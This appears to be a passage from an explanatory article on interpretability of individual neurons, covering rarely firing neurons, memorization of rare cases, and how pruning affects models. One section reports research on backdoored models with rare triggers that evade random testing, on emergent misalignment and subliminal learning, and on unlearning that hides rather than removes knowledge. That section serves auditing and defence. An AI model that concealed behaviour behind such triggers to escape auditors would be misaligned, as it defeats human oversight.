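For language models, Cammarata's evidence is less complete. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative activations, counted separately) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. These figures depend on which weak activations the audit ignores and on what counts as one job. Cammarata explains many of the odd cases as neurons that extended what they detect to related text. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". inneratom-ai has announced a labeling study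 to test the 90% figure.

Tigges and colleagues reached a similar but more qualified conclusion about Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most of its neurons have a single role or one role that far outweighs the rest, but some are genuinely polysemantic.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the same contribution in two unrelated contexts, helping to produce "John" when the model has to name either the fourth Gospel's author or John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That figure wouldn't include a neuron that contributes one concept in one text and an unrelated one in another, so it doesn't rule out unrelated concepts sharing a neuron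 in other ways.

The evidence on the other side also has gaps. The toy models show that superposition can arise when a network is short of space, but they don't show that it arises among the neurons of a large language model. Turner and colleagues measured interference weights in a trained language model, but the model was very small, and they attribute the weights to crowding in the residual stream, where Linsefors also accepts that superposition occurs.

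Many neurons can do the same job, even if nearly every neuron has only one. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Neurons in different layers can therefore add to the same signal, which may be how six neurons in six layers of Llama can substitute for one another after "an".

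## Can a neuron that looks unused be kept for rare inputs?

Yes, and a test on millions of tokens can easily miss such a neuron. A neuron that stays silent over 10 million tokens could still fire about 300,000 times in a trillion. There are good reasons to expect networks to store rare cases, but how often a rare case gets its own neuron is much less clear, since a network can also store it in neurons that respond to common inputs.

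### What silence proves

If a neuron fires on a random token with probability p, it stays silent over N independent tokens with probability (1 − p)^N. For small p this is close to e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN is about 3. A neuron that fires on more than about 3/N of tokens would therefore fire at least once in about 95% or more of samples of N tokens, so if a neuron stays silent throughout one sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is about 3/N.

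| Silent tokens | Upper bound on p | Firings this allows in a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 10 million | 3 in 10 million | 300,000 |
| 20 million, as in the OPT study | 3 in 20 million | 150,000 |
| 10 billion | 3 in 10 billion | 300 |

The bound is only an upper limit, and the true number of firings could be zero. Halving the bound takes twice as much text, and lowering it to one firing in a trillion tokens would take 3 trillion tokens in which the neuron never fires.

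The 3/N bound also applies only to a single neuron chosen in advance. If 10,000 neurons each fired at a rate of exactly 3/N, about 500 of them would stay silent by chance and be wrongly listed as dead. To be 95% confident that no neuron in a model of 500,000 is silent by chance, the bound has to rise to about 16/N. After 10 million tokens, a silent neuron could then still fire up to 1.6 million times in a trillion tokens.

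Neurons that fire this rarely can still learn. If each training step uses a million tokens, a neuron that fires on 3 tokens in 10 million fires at least once, and so gets a gradient, in about 26% of steps. Such a neuron can look dead in a large test even though it has had hundreds of thousands of useful updates.

The same arithmetic applies to the masking test on VGG16. Even if silencing the unselected neurons had changed none of the 3,200 test answers, it could still change about one answer in 1,070 on other pictures. That result would therefore not rule out the possibility Hada and colleagues raised, that some of those neurons are useful for only a few specific pictures.

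### Correlated text and targeted inputs

Tokens in real text aren't independent. Words cluster by topic, and Mirzadeh and colleagues found that neighboring tokens activate many of the same neurons. A neuron's inactivity across a sample is therefore weaker evidence that it is unused than the number of tokens suggests.

Suppose a neuron responds to the name of an obscure mineral. On average, one document in 10,000 contains the name, each of those documents uses it 20 times, and every document is 1,000 tokens long. The neuron then fires on an average of 2 tokens in a million, almost seven times the bound for 10 million silent tokens. A sample of 10 million tokens contains only 10,000 documents, so there is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the mineral. If tokens were independent, the chance of missing it would be about 2 in a billion.

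Counting documents is safer than counting tokens. A neuron that never fires in a sample of 10,000 documents could still fire in 3 of every 10,000. A trillion tokens make a billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, so the neuron could be active in 300,000 documents rather than on 300,000 tokens. At 20 firings per document, that is 6 million firings. Even documents can be too small a unit, for example if thousands of them come from one website.

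The bound also applies only to inputs from the same source as the test data. A neuron that never fires on ten million tokens of English news could still fire often on Turkish poetry.

Targeted inputs can test for a rare trigger much more efficiently than additional random text. If a trigger appears on one token in 10 million, it takes about 30 million random tokens to have a 95% chance of including it, but someone who suspects what the trigger is can write it into a text directly. Suppose each such text would activate the neuron half the time if the guess were right. Five texts that all fail to activate it are enough to reject the guess, because a correct guess would produce that result only 3% of the time (0.5⁵).

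Tigges and colleagues had a language model write text based on short descriptions of what neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B respond to. The text activated those neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, so activations that are extremely rare in ordinary text can be easy to produce on purpose. However, writing such a description requires examples that activate the neuron. A completely silent neuron has none, so its incoming weights are the only clue to what might activate it.

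### Why training should store rare cases

Feldman (2019) proved in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that when data have a long tail of rare cases, a learner that ignores them can't get close to the best possible accuracy. This is the best theoretical reason to expect networks to store rare cases, and it contradicted the usual view that a good learner should ignore oddities in its training data.

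The theory treats each class as a mixture of many kinds of case. Pictures of birds, for instance, include different species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few kinds are common and many are rare, so some have only one example in the training set. Feldman calls those examples singletons.

Some singletons come from kinds with a frequency of around 1/n, which will probably appear again in new data. Others come from kinds so rare that another example will almost never appear. A single example doesn't show which sort it is, so the learner has to fit both to avoid missing the useful ones.

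Here is an example with 10,000 training examples and two groups of rare kinds. The rest of the data consists of common kinds.

| Kinds of case | Number of kinds | Frequency of each | Expected singletons | Share of new data those singletons' kinds cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 368 | 3.7% |
| Outliers | 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 99 | 0.01% |

Fitting the 99 outliers gains almost nothing. But a learner that can't tell the groups apart, and so avoids fitting any of the 467 singletons, gets them all wrong and has an error rate on new data about 3.7 percentage points higher than necessary.

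Feldman's theorem makes this exact. Counting only singletons, it gives

excess error ≥ τ₁ × (expected number of singletons the learner gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a kind and E is an average over kinds. The chance that a kind appears exactly once is proportional to α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the expected frequency of a kind that has appeared once. In the example it is about 0.79/n, and 467 × 0.79/10,000 gives the same 3.7%.

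Feldman also works out a case with 50,000 examples and 50,000 kinds whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so the i-th most common kind is 1/i times as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the examples are singletons, meaning the only example of their kind, and each one that a learner fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to its error, where n is the number of examples. With ten classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit the singletons does about 7 percentage points worse.

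The argument depends on several assumptions. Kinds with frequencies near 1/n must together make up a sizable share of the data; otherwise τ₁ is negligible. The learner must not know in advance which kinds are common or be able to work out a rare kind's label from the other kinds. Fitting one example must also help with others of its kind, a condition Feldman calls coupling. If some labels are wrong, the label the learner sees must still be the one most likely to be right.

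There is evidence that memorizing individual examples helps accuracy on real image data. Feldman cites results for privacy-protecting training methods, which limit how much any one example can affect the model and so prevent it from memorizing individual labels. Such a method reached 98% accuracy on handwritten digits, compared with 99.2% for ordinary training, and 82.7% on the harder SVHN images, compared with 92.8%. These methods also add noise to training, which may account for part of the drop in accuracy.

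Later work by Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang gives more direct evidence. They found pairs of unusual, similar-looking pictures, one in the training set and one in the test set, where removing the training picture sharply reduced accuracy on the test picture but had no significant effect on other test pictures.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, cautions that it is unclear whether theoretical settings of this kind generalize to more typical datasets. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that memorizing rare cases can also help a model handle new combinations of those cases. If so, a stored case may be useful more often than its own frequency suggests.

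### From memorized examples to neurons

Feldman's result concerns what a learning method outputs, not where a network stores anything. The definition of memorization makes this clear. For a training example with input x and label y,

memorization = Pr(model trained with the example gives y for x) − Pr(model trained without it gives y for x)

If the first probability is 95% and the second is 20%, the score is 0.75. Feldman suggests treating any score above a constant such as 0.5 as memorization. The calculation doesn't involve neurons, so it also applies to models without them. For example, a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives a new example the label of the most similar stored one, memorizes the label of any training example whose closest neighbor has a different label.

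The way networks learn gives reason to doubt that an example that appears only once gets its own neuron. A ReLU neuron that doesn't fire on an example gets no gradient from it, so training on that example can only adjust neurons that already fire on it, and most of those probably fire on many other inputs too. Thousands of repetitions can gradually make a neuron specialize, which is presumably how OPT's token detectors formed, but a single appearance is more likely to leave small changes in many neurons.

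Rarity is also relative to the amount of training data. In a training set of a trillion tokens, Feldman's argument is mainly about cases that appear once or a few times. A neuron that fired only once in those trillion tokens would have a 99.999% chance of being silent on a random sample of 10 million, so no random sample of practical size would be likely to find it. But as the table of bounds shows, a case could appear 300,000 times during training and still be absent from a sample of 10 million tokens. Neurons for rare inputs seem much more plausible when the inputs appear that often.

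### Neurons that matter for rare tokens

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, looked for neurons that are especially important for predicting rare tokens. In a sample of 25,088 tokens of web text, they focused on correctly spelled English words from the less common half of the vocabulary. They mean-ablated each neuron in the last layer in turn and averaged the absolute change in each token's loss.

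They then ranked the neurons by this score. Over the middle of the ranking, influence followed a power law, meaning it was proportional to rank^(−κ) for some constant κ. If κ were 0.5, for example, the neuron ranked 400th would have half the influence of the one ranked 100th. In Pythia-410M, a small language model, the top 1.7% of neurons were above this curve, on what Liu and colleagues call a plateau. About another 11% followed the curve. Among the remaining 87.4%, influence fell much faster with rank and was negligible. The plateau was absent at the start of training and developed gradually.

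*Distributed Specialization* (Liu, Wang and Li, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, added a comparison with common tokens. About 1% of neurons formed a plateau for rare tokens, but none formed for common ones. The result held across several sizes of GPT-2 and Pythia.

This comparison matters because ablation tends to look more damaging on rare tokens. Suppose removing a neuron lowers the correct token's logit by 1 and leaves the others unchanged. The loss would rise by about 0.16 nats if the model had given that token a probability of 90%, but by about 0.99 nats if it had given it 1%. But this effect would raise every neuron's score on rare tokens, so it doesn't explain why a small group scores higher than the rest.

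The neurons in this group aren't copies of one another. In the first study, Liu and colleagues separated neurons that boost rare tokens from neurons that suppress them, and in five models the average correlation within either group was at most 0.052. But the neurons are somewhat coordinated. In Pythia-2.8B, the number of weighted sums needed to describe 95% of the variation in the plateau neurons' activations was 72% of the number of neurons, compared with 89% for random neurons. The plateau neurons also didn't form clearly separate clusters, so the model doesn't seem to have a distinct module for rare tokens.

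A small group of neurons seems to matter disproportionately for rare tokens, but these neurons may not be rarely active. They could fire throughout ordinary text and, for instance, shift probability from common tokens toward rare ones. We can't tell from the ablation scores whether they fire often or only rarely.

The method can barely detect neurons that matter only on rare inputs. A neuron that changed the loss by 5 nats on one of 25,088 tokens and had no effect on the others would have an average effect of only 0.0002 nats. A neuron that never fired in the sample could still fire on one token in 8,400. Some of the 87.4% with negligible influence could therefore be essential on inputs that the sample barely covered or missed.

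Liu and colleagues also excluded the rarest tokens from the second study because they behaved inconsistently across analyses. That was reasonable for finding a stable pattern, but it removed the tokens most likely to have dedicated neurons. Both studies also cover only the last layer, whereas the token detectors in OPT were mostly in the early layers.

### A neuron with a rare second role

A neuron can also have a common role and a rare one. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that usually responds to Colorado but has a rare second mode for tornadoes. In their usage, a mode is a group of firings in which the neuron plays the same role. They identify modes by tracing which earlier neurons activate the neuron and how later neurons use its output. The two roles may be related, since Colorado has tornadoes and both "Colorado" and "tornado" end in "-ado".

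This neuron would never appear on a list of dead neurons, but its rare role is still easy to miss. Suppose, for illustration, that tornadoes accounted for one in 1,000 of its strong firings. A random sample of 50 strong firings would have a 95% chance of containing no tornadoes, and by the 3/N rule it would take about 3,000 to rule out a second role that common. Looking only at the strongest firings could be even worse, because tornado firings that were a little weaker might never be included.

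A neuron's description can also score well in tests even if it omits a rare role. Tigges and colleagues report 95% accuracy when using descriptions to predict whether a neuron will fire in a passage, where the alternative is random text. If a role accounts for one firing in 1,000, leaving it out of the description would barely affect that accuracy.

Automated descriptions of when a neuron activates can miss more than rare inputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps the model produce "John" for both the Gospel author and the password cracker. According to Shone and Dunlap, the neuron's description doesn't mention John, so someone who relied on it would look for the neuron's effects in the wrong texts.

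### How much depends on the dataset

Four days after Goodfire published these results, testingthewaters (2026) objected in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that conclusions about neurons depend on which texts researchers examine. The paper argues that people want to understand a model's internals partly to predict what it will do in situations nobody has tried, and that an account of its neurons that works on familiar text may not help with that.

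testingthewaters asked what texts Goodfire had used and listed several kinds that would make a harder test:

- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself, such as observations from a randomly generated process
- random words strung together
- "glitch" tokens, which make models behave strangely
- system prompts and other documents given special emphasis late in training
- prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards

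The post reports no experiments, so it doesn't show that Goodfire's conclusions fail on such texts. But Shone and Dunlap list the concern among the observations that led researchers away from studying individual neurons, citing work from 2021 in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset.

The concern applies to counts of unused neurons as well as to descriptions. Goodfire's estimate of the share of neurons a model needs for each token is an average over some collection of text, and the model might need a different share for a prompt full of glitch tokens. This probably matters more for some neurons than for others. Dewulf and colleagues found almost the same dead neurons in Rnj-1 on web text, code and mathematics, but none of those datasets resembles the texts on this list.

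Some of the listed texts are better than others for finding neurons that respond to rare inputs. Random words may activate a neuron with no learned function because its weighted sum happens to be high on a strange input. A system prompt that appeared many times late in training is more informative, since a neuron that fires only on that prompt may well have learned to do so.

### Rare triggers planted on purpose

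Someone can also deliberately train a model to respond differently to a rare input. A model with a backdoor behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase, which makes it act in a way its users don't expect. Random testing is very unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because whoever plants it can choose a trigger that almost never appears in ordinary text.

Shone and Dunlap avoid the search for inputs by comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original model. A neuron responsible for the new behavior should differ between the two, even if nobody knows what triggers that behavior.

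They applied this to models with backdoors and to two other kinds of hidden change, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more broadly. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in the finetuned models.

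A case study of finetuning found that it reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. So a rare behavior doesn't need an otherwise silent neuron. If a planted response relies on neurons that also serve ordinary functions, deleting every dead neuron could leave the response intact.

Unlearning methods, which try to make models forget hazardous knowledge, have a similar problem. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, apparently through mechanisms that resemble a backdoor. A model could therefore fail questions on a subject and still contain the facts, much as a neuron can be silent in a test and still work.

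Comparing a model with its original requires a copy of the original. The comparison works for changes made in finetuning. If a rare response developed during the model's first training run, the nearest equivalent would be to compare copies saved during that run, but nearly every neuron would differ between them.

Without a trigger or an original model, hidden behavior is much harder to deal with. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models of up to 8 billion parameters by adding a fixed vector to each model's activations. A vector built from six general questions, which earlier work had used to detect backdoored models, did no better than random vectors. A vector built from the trigger worked better, but Harabor and colleagues point out that a user wouldn't know the trigger.

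### Telling a rare-input neuron from a superfluous one

The best evidence that a neuron is kept for rare inputs is a set of realistic inputs on which it fires and the model predicts worse without it. Firing alone isn't enough. In the four-neuron network, the neuron labeled Dead determined the answer on the new input (−1, 0), but it is useful there only if that answer is right, and we can't determine that from the three original inputs.

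A neuron could also help on one such input by luck. If a useless neuron's accidental firings were as likely to help as to harm, it would help on all of ten new inputs of the same kind only about once in 1,000 tries. The ablation also has to include any near-copies of the neuron, because they could still supply a signal the network needs and make that signal look unnecessary.

A neuron that rarely fires doesn't necessarily represent a rare concept. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* reports that in sparse autoencoders, whose units learn to represent concepts, more than half of the units fired on fewer than one input in 10,000. Almost all of these rarely active units had nearly the same incoming weights, and 95% of them fired at once on one input. If a group of rarely active neurons all respond to the same inputs, they probably don't specialize in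 different rare cases.

A neuron's weights can sometimes prove that it is superfluous, which a longer random sample cannot do. If its outgoing weights are all zero, it cannot affect the network's output on any input. If the largest possible value of its weighted sum is below zero, as for the neuron that one large update killed in the earlier example, no allowed input can activate it. This is easy to check when every input to the neuron has a known range. Deep in a network, those ranges are hard to determine, and the calculated upper limit on the sum is usually too high to rule out activation.

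Saved starting weights can help too. A ReLU neuron that never fired during training received no gradient, so only weight decay can have changed its incoming weights, and weight decay shrinks them all by the same proportion. If the final weights are just the random starting weights scaled down, the neuron has learned nothing. Weights that changed by different proportions show that the neuron was active at some point, though it may have died since.

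For neurons that did learn something, the most useful record would be a count of how often each one fires during training. Counting takes very little compute, and over a trillion tokens it covers 100,000 times as much text as a test on 10 million tokens. The counts from late in training matter most, because a neuron may fire early on and then stop permanently.

The most thorough check is to run the finished model on all of its training data. If a ReLU neuron outputs zero on every example, it can't be storing any case the model learned from, however rare, though it might still fire on new inputs. If it fires on only a few examples, ablating it on those inputs can show whether the model needs it there.

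## What does a network lose when apparently spare neurons are removed?

Removing apparently spare neurons tends to reduce a network's performance most on hard and unusual inputs, and an average score can hide this loss. In one mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, removing 10% of the neurons lowered accuracy by about two percentage points, but removing 35% lowered it by 37 points. Rare facts may be an exception, since compressed language models keep a larger share of them than of well-known facts.

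### Scoring neurons for removal

The most direct way to score a neuron is to ablate it and measure how much the loss changes, but this is slow in a large model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) instead estimate the change from the gradient, which they calculate once and reuse for every neuron.

Other scores use only the sizes of a neuron's activations and outgoing weights. Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models*, use

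score = average size of the outgoing weights × √(average squared activation)

For example, outgoing weights of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.2 have an average size of 0.2. If the neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 0 and 4, the average square is 4 and its root is 2, so the score is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The score roughly estimates how much the layer's output would change without the neuron. Engineers delete the neurons with the lowest scores.

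Two very different neurons can have the same score. Suppose both have outgoing weights with an average size of 1.

| | Steady neuron | Occasional neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 0.01 on every token | 1 on one token in 10,000, otherwise 0 |
| Average squared activation | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Score | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Largest activation lost by removing it | 0.01 | 1 |

If a neuron shifts the layer's output by the same tiny amount on every token, adding a constant to the output makes up for its removal exactly. Another neuron might be active on only one token in 10,000, but with a signal 100 times as large. If that signal decides the answer, removing the neuron lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, which nobody would notice. But removing 1,000 such neurons, each active on different tokens, would lower accuracy by 10 percentage points.

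Squaring the activations at least gives strong ones more weight. With a plain average, the occasional neuron would score 0.0001, a hundredth of the steady neuron's score, and would be among the first removed.

### The text used to calculate the score

Scores also depend on the calibration data, the often small sample of text that engineers run through the model to measure activations. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) used 32 passages of 512 tokens, or 16,384 tokens, for most of their pruning methods. If tokens were independent, the occasional neuron would have a 19% chance of never firing in such a sample, which would give it a score of zero. It would have a 51% chance of firing at most once and scoring below the steady neuron. Otherwise it would score above it, so which of the two an engineer removed first would be nearly random.

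*NIRVANA* (2025) points out that scores can vary more for whole neurons than for single weights. It also finds that the quality, diversity and quantity of the calibration data don't reliably predict how well the pruned model works. *GPrune-LLM* (2026) uses a second set of text to check whether each neuron's ranking is stable.

*Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) compared 15 sources of calibration text. Text that was harder for the model to predict tended to preserve general abilities better, but mathematics and coding worse. Averaging over mostly general tests hides this trade-off and can make the choice of text look unimportant.

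Jing and colleagues cite a more dramatic case, in which researchers removed neurons holding 25% of Qwen3-8B's parameters. When the researchers chose the neurons using scores calculated from prompts alone, accuracy on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems, fell from 61.4% to 2.2%. When they calculated the scores from the model's own responses instead, and gave more weight to responses that pruning damaged, the pruned model's accuracy was 25.7%. Evidently, many of the neurons that looked spare while the model read a question were needed to answer it.

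### Mathematics and coding models

In April 2026, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, tested this kind of pruning on four Qwen2.5 models, a mathematics model and a coding model at each of two sizes. They scored each neuron by how much more active it was on the model's specialty than on other text:

selectivity = (average activation on the specialty − average activation on other text) / standard deviation

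The other text was everyday conversations and questions about short passages. The researchers removed the neurons with the lowest selectivity, taking the same share from every layer. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Neurons removed | Mathematics, 7B | Mathematics, 1.5B | Coding, 7B | Coding, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 84.0 | 85.4 | 62.8 |
| 5% | 93.3 | 82.5 | 81.7 | 47.6 |
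| 10% | 92.2 | 82.1 | 79.3 | 45.1 |
| 15% | 89.2 | 76.5 | 74.4 | 38.4 |
| 20% | 85.7 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| 35% | 57.9 | 22.4 | 43.3 | 6.7 |
| 35%, then finetuned | 73.8 | 51.3 | 68.3 | 31.1 |

Siam and colleagues put the threshold for a steep decline at 15 to 20% of neurons removed. That fits the mathematics models fairly well, but the smaller coding model dropped from 103 to 78 solved problems, out of 164, after losing only 5% of its neurons. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences between rows mean little.

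Removing random neurons did more damage at every level, so the selectivity score does help identify which neurons a model needs. Removing the most selective neurons was far worse. The models nearly failed when 5% were removed, and near 10% they lost all ability on their specialty and produced incoherent text. Siam and colleagues conclude that the essential neurons are a small part of the network, though 10% of the neurons in the 7-billion-parameter models is about 54,000.

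Removing the neurons with low selectivity changed the models' answers on conversation and passage questions more than removing random neurons or the most selective ones did. Many of the neurons that looked spare in a mathematics model were therefore used for other tasks. Some were also used for mathematics, since a neuron can have low selectivity and still be active on mathematics. For example, a neuron with an average activation of 0.5 on mathematics and 0.8 on other text can get the same score as one with 0.1 and 0.4, although it is five times as active on mathematics.

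The accuracy scores also did not reflect a serious fault. With 30% of its neurons removed, the larger mathematics model still solved 68.7% of the problems, but it failed to stop properly on 99.7% of them. It often gave the correct answer and then repeated symbols or phrases until it reached its output limit.

### Why accuracy holds and then falls

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?*, offer an explanation for thresholds like this one. They pruned two image classifiers in small steps without retraining them. Accuracy stayed near 92% until they had removed 14.6% of ResNet-56's parameters and 59.8% of VGG-19's. By the time they had removed 39.7% and 77.4%, respectively, it had fallen to about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

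Researchers pruned a network in steps and, at each step, broke its score for a picture into contributions from groups of image patches. For example, a group might raise the score for "cat" only if an ear and a whisker are both visible. Before accuracy began to fall, pruning had removed about 70% of the total strength of contributions from groups of four or more patches, but only 18% from smaller groups. The lost contributions almost canceled out, because about half had raised the score and half had lowered it. Accuracy fell when pruning cut further into the smaller groups' contributions.

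Li and colleagues compare the complex patterns to noise, partly because a second network, trained on the test pictures, mostly hadn't learned the same ones. But the second network would also lack a pattern memorized from one unusual training picture, unless the test pictures included a similar one. By Feldman's long-tail argument, some of those patterns are useful, so pruning may remove useful patterns along with noise even when accuracy doesn't change.

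### Redundant reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Jing and colleagues argue in their October 2026 paper that some neurons in these models are redundant because they contribute little to the output, and others because they contribute to reasoning that the answer doesn't need. They define redundant reasoning as whatever a long correct solution contains beyond a shorter correct solution to the same problem.

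Pruning by an ordinary score keeps the neurons behind redundant reasoning because they are active while the model reasons. To find them, Jing and colleagues compared each neuron's activations on long and short correct solutions to the same problems. They matched the tokens by position, since long solutions have more late tokens. They then removed some of the neurons that were clearly more active on the long solutions, but kept those with the highest ordinary scores.

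Most of these neurons are somewhat more active throughout long solutions, rather than responding to a particular word such as "Wait". The typical one ranked near the middle of its layer on the ordinary score, so pruning by that score would have kept most of them.

The experiment removed about 23% of the neurons in every layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Choosing those neurons with the ordinary score reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 87.6% to 85.7%, but roughly doubled the length of the model's reasoning, from 386 to 799 tokens. The new method changed only 5.3% of the choices about which neurons to remove, and shortened the reasoning to 735 tokens at the same accuracy. It did not shorten the reasoning on AIME.

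After further training to make the models concise, the new method's advantage grew to between 8% and 22%, depending on the test. The evidence is limited to one model and one training run per setting, but it adds a case that the senses of "unused" in the first section don't cover, in which a neuron is active and affects the output, but removing it can improve the output.

The same experiment shows that an average can hide uneven damage. With the ordinary score, accuracy on MATH-500, a harder set of problems, fell by 3.1 percentage points. Jing and colleagues grouped the problems by how long models usually reason about them.

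| MATH-500 problems | Share of the test | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter half | 50% | 0 |
| Middle group | 30% | 3.2 |
| Longest group | 20% | 10.5 |

The group that needed the most reasoning accounts for about two-thirds of the total loss.

### Atypical pictures

Hooker and colleagues had found a similar pattern in image classifiers in 2019. They trained 30 networks on ImageNet at each level of pruning, removing individual weights gradually during training so the networks could adapt. For each picture, they compared the most common answer among the pruned networks with the most common answer among the unpruned ones. They also tested whether accuracy on each of the 1,000 classes had changed by more or less than the average.

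| Weights removed | Average accuracy | Classes with an unusual change | Pictures with a new most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | | |
| 30% | 76.5% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% | 75.9% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% | 75.0% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% | 72.6% | 637 | 5,136 |

The changes in the first row could be mostly chance. The test had a 5% false-positive rate, so about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass it even if pruning affected them all equally. Storing the weights at half precision, which barely affects accuracy, produced 58 such classes and changed the answer for 2,019 pictures. But at 70% and 90% pruning, the changes are far too numerous to be chance, and the classes that did worse than average lost much more than the others gained.

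The affected pictures were hard even for unpruned networks, which classified only 39.8% of them correctly. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to examine a sample of pictures. In the sample, 43.6% of the affected pictures required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 8.9% of the others. But 20.1% of the affected pictures had a wrong or inadequate label, also compared with 8.9% of the others, so some of the changed answers weren't mistakes.

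Pruning also made the networks more fragile. At 90% pruning, accuracy fell by 40% relative to the unpruned networks on pictures with one kind of added noise, but by only 8% on pictures with altered brightness. Hooker and colleagues suggest that networks use most of their capacity for unusual examples. This is consistent with their results, but they didn't trace any example to particular weights.

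### Do rare facts go first?

Wu and colleagues compressed three language models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and found that the models lost famous facts before obscure ones. The opposite might be expected if much of a network's capacity goes to rare cases. Their 11 compression methods included pruning weights, removing whole layers and storing weights less precisely. They tested the models on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions, which they divided into thirds by how often people view the Wikipedia page of each question's subject.

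The models were more accurate on popular subjects both before and after mild compression. But in 104 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting, they kept a larger share of their original accuracy on the least popular third of subjects than on the most popular third. For example, with 5% of its layers removed, one model lost 19% of its correct answers on the least popular subjects and about 40% on the others. The pattern was weaker on a second set of questions, where it held in 82 of 105 combinations.

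Guessing could explain part of this. Suppose a model gets 5% of the answers in each group right by guessing, and another 5% of the obscure ones and 40% of the famous ones right from stored facts. If pruning removes half of the stored facts in each group and doesn't affect the guesses, accuracy falls from 10% to 7.5% on obscure subjects and from 45% to 25% on famous ones. The obscure group keeps 75% of its accuracy and the famous group 56%, although both lost the same share of facts. Some PopQA questions seem easy to guess, such as which country a town is in.

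The obscure subjects aren't extremely rare, since each has a Wikipedia page, and none of the methods selected individual neurons for removal. The results are good evidence against a general rule that networks lose rare facts first, but they hardly test whether removing a rarely active neuron makes the network fail on the one case that neuron responds to.

Pruning does seem to selectively remove another kind of stored detail, the passages that a model can recite word for word. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) removed attention heads, rather than neurons, from GPT-2-XL and two other models. The pruned models could recite less of their training text, yet largely kept their language ability when the heads were chosen for a language task. Removing random heads sometimes reduced recitation even more, but GPT-2-XL's accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 61% to 20%. An ordinary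 language test wouldn't reveal the lost passages, and a developer worried about privacy or copyright might be glad to lose them.

### Removing units that rarely fire

Truong, Bavaresco and Hasson, in *The Impact of Rarely-firing Nodes in Neural Networks on Representational Geometry*, removed units only because their output was usually zero. They trained 50 small LeNet5 networks on handwritten digits and small color pictures. In the last layer before classification, about 40% of the units output zero on more than 80% of the pictures.

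Researchers measured how similar a layer's activations were for every pair of pictures. Leaving out the 20% of units that fired least did not change the overall pattern of similarities. Yet those units alone accounted for 10% to 50% of the variation in the full pattern, so they seem to carry a weaker version of information that the other units also supply.

Truong and colleagues used VGG-19 to predict how similar people judge pairs of pictures to be. They tested six sets of 120 pictures each. For most sets, the 20% of units that fired most often predicted the judgments about as well as the whole layer did. For the furniture and vegetable sets, including the rarely firing units made the predictions slightly but significantly worse.

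The improvement may come from the similarity measure, which is a correlation. If a unit is zero for two pictures while most other units are active, the shared zero raises the pictures' measured similarity. In an example from Truong and colleagues, two lists of five activations have a correlation of −0.06, and adding a zero to both lists raises it to 0.62. So removing silent units can improve a model of human judgment without improving the network.

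Some units output zero on all 120 pictures in a set but responded to other pictures. Those that output zero for fruit responded strongly to repeated vertical patterns, including those in some pictures of dogs and people. Deleting these units after testing only fruit would have removed information about other kinds of picture.

### Skills that share neurons

Michaud and colleagues studied the reverse problem of removing unwanted skills from a general model while keeping one narrow skill. They trained small networks on strings of zeros and ones. Some digits selected a task, and the correct answer depended on whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even. The networks learned two complex skills that used different positions.

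Michaud and colleagues then pruned the neurons that mattered least to the first skill, removing as many as they could while still being able to restore that skill with a little training. They could often partly restore the second skill as well. The two skills were much more entangled in some networks than in others, even when the networks differed only in their random starting weights.

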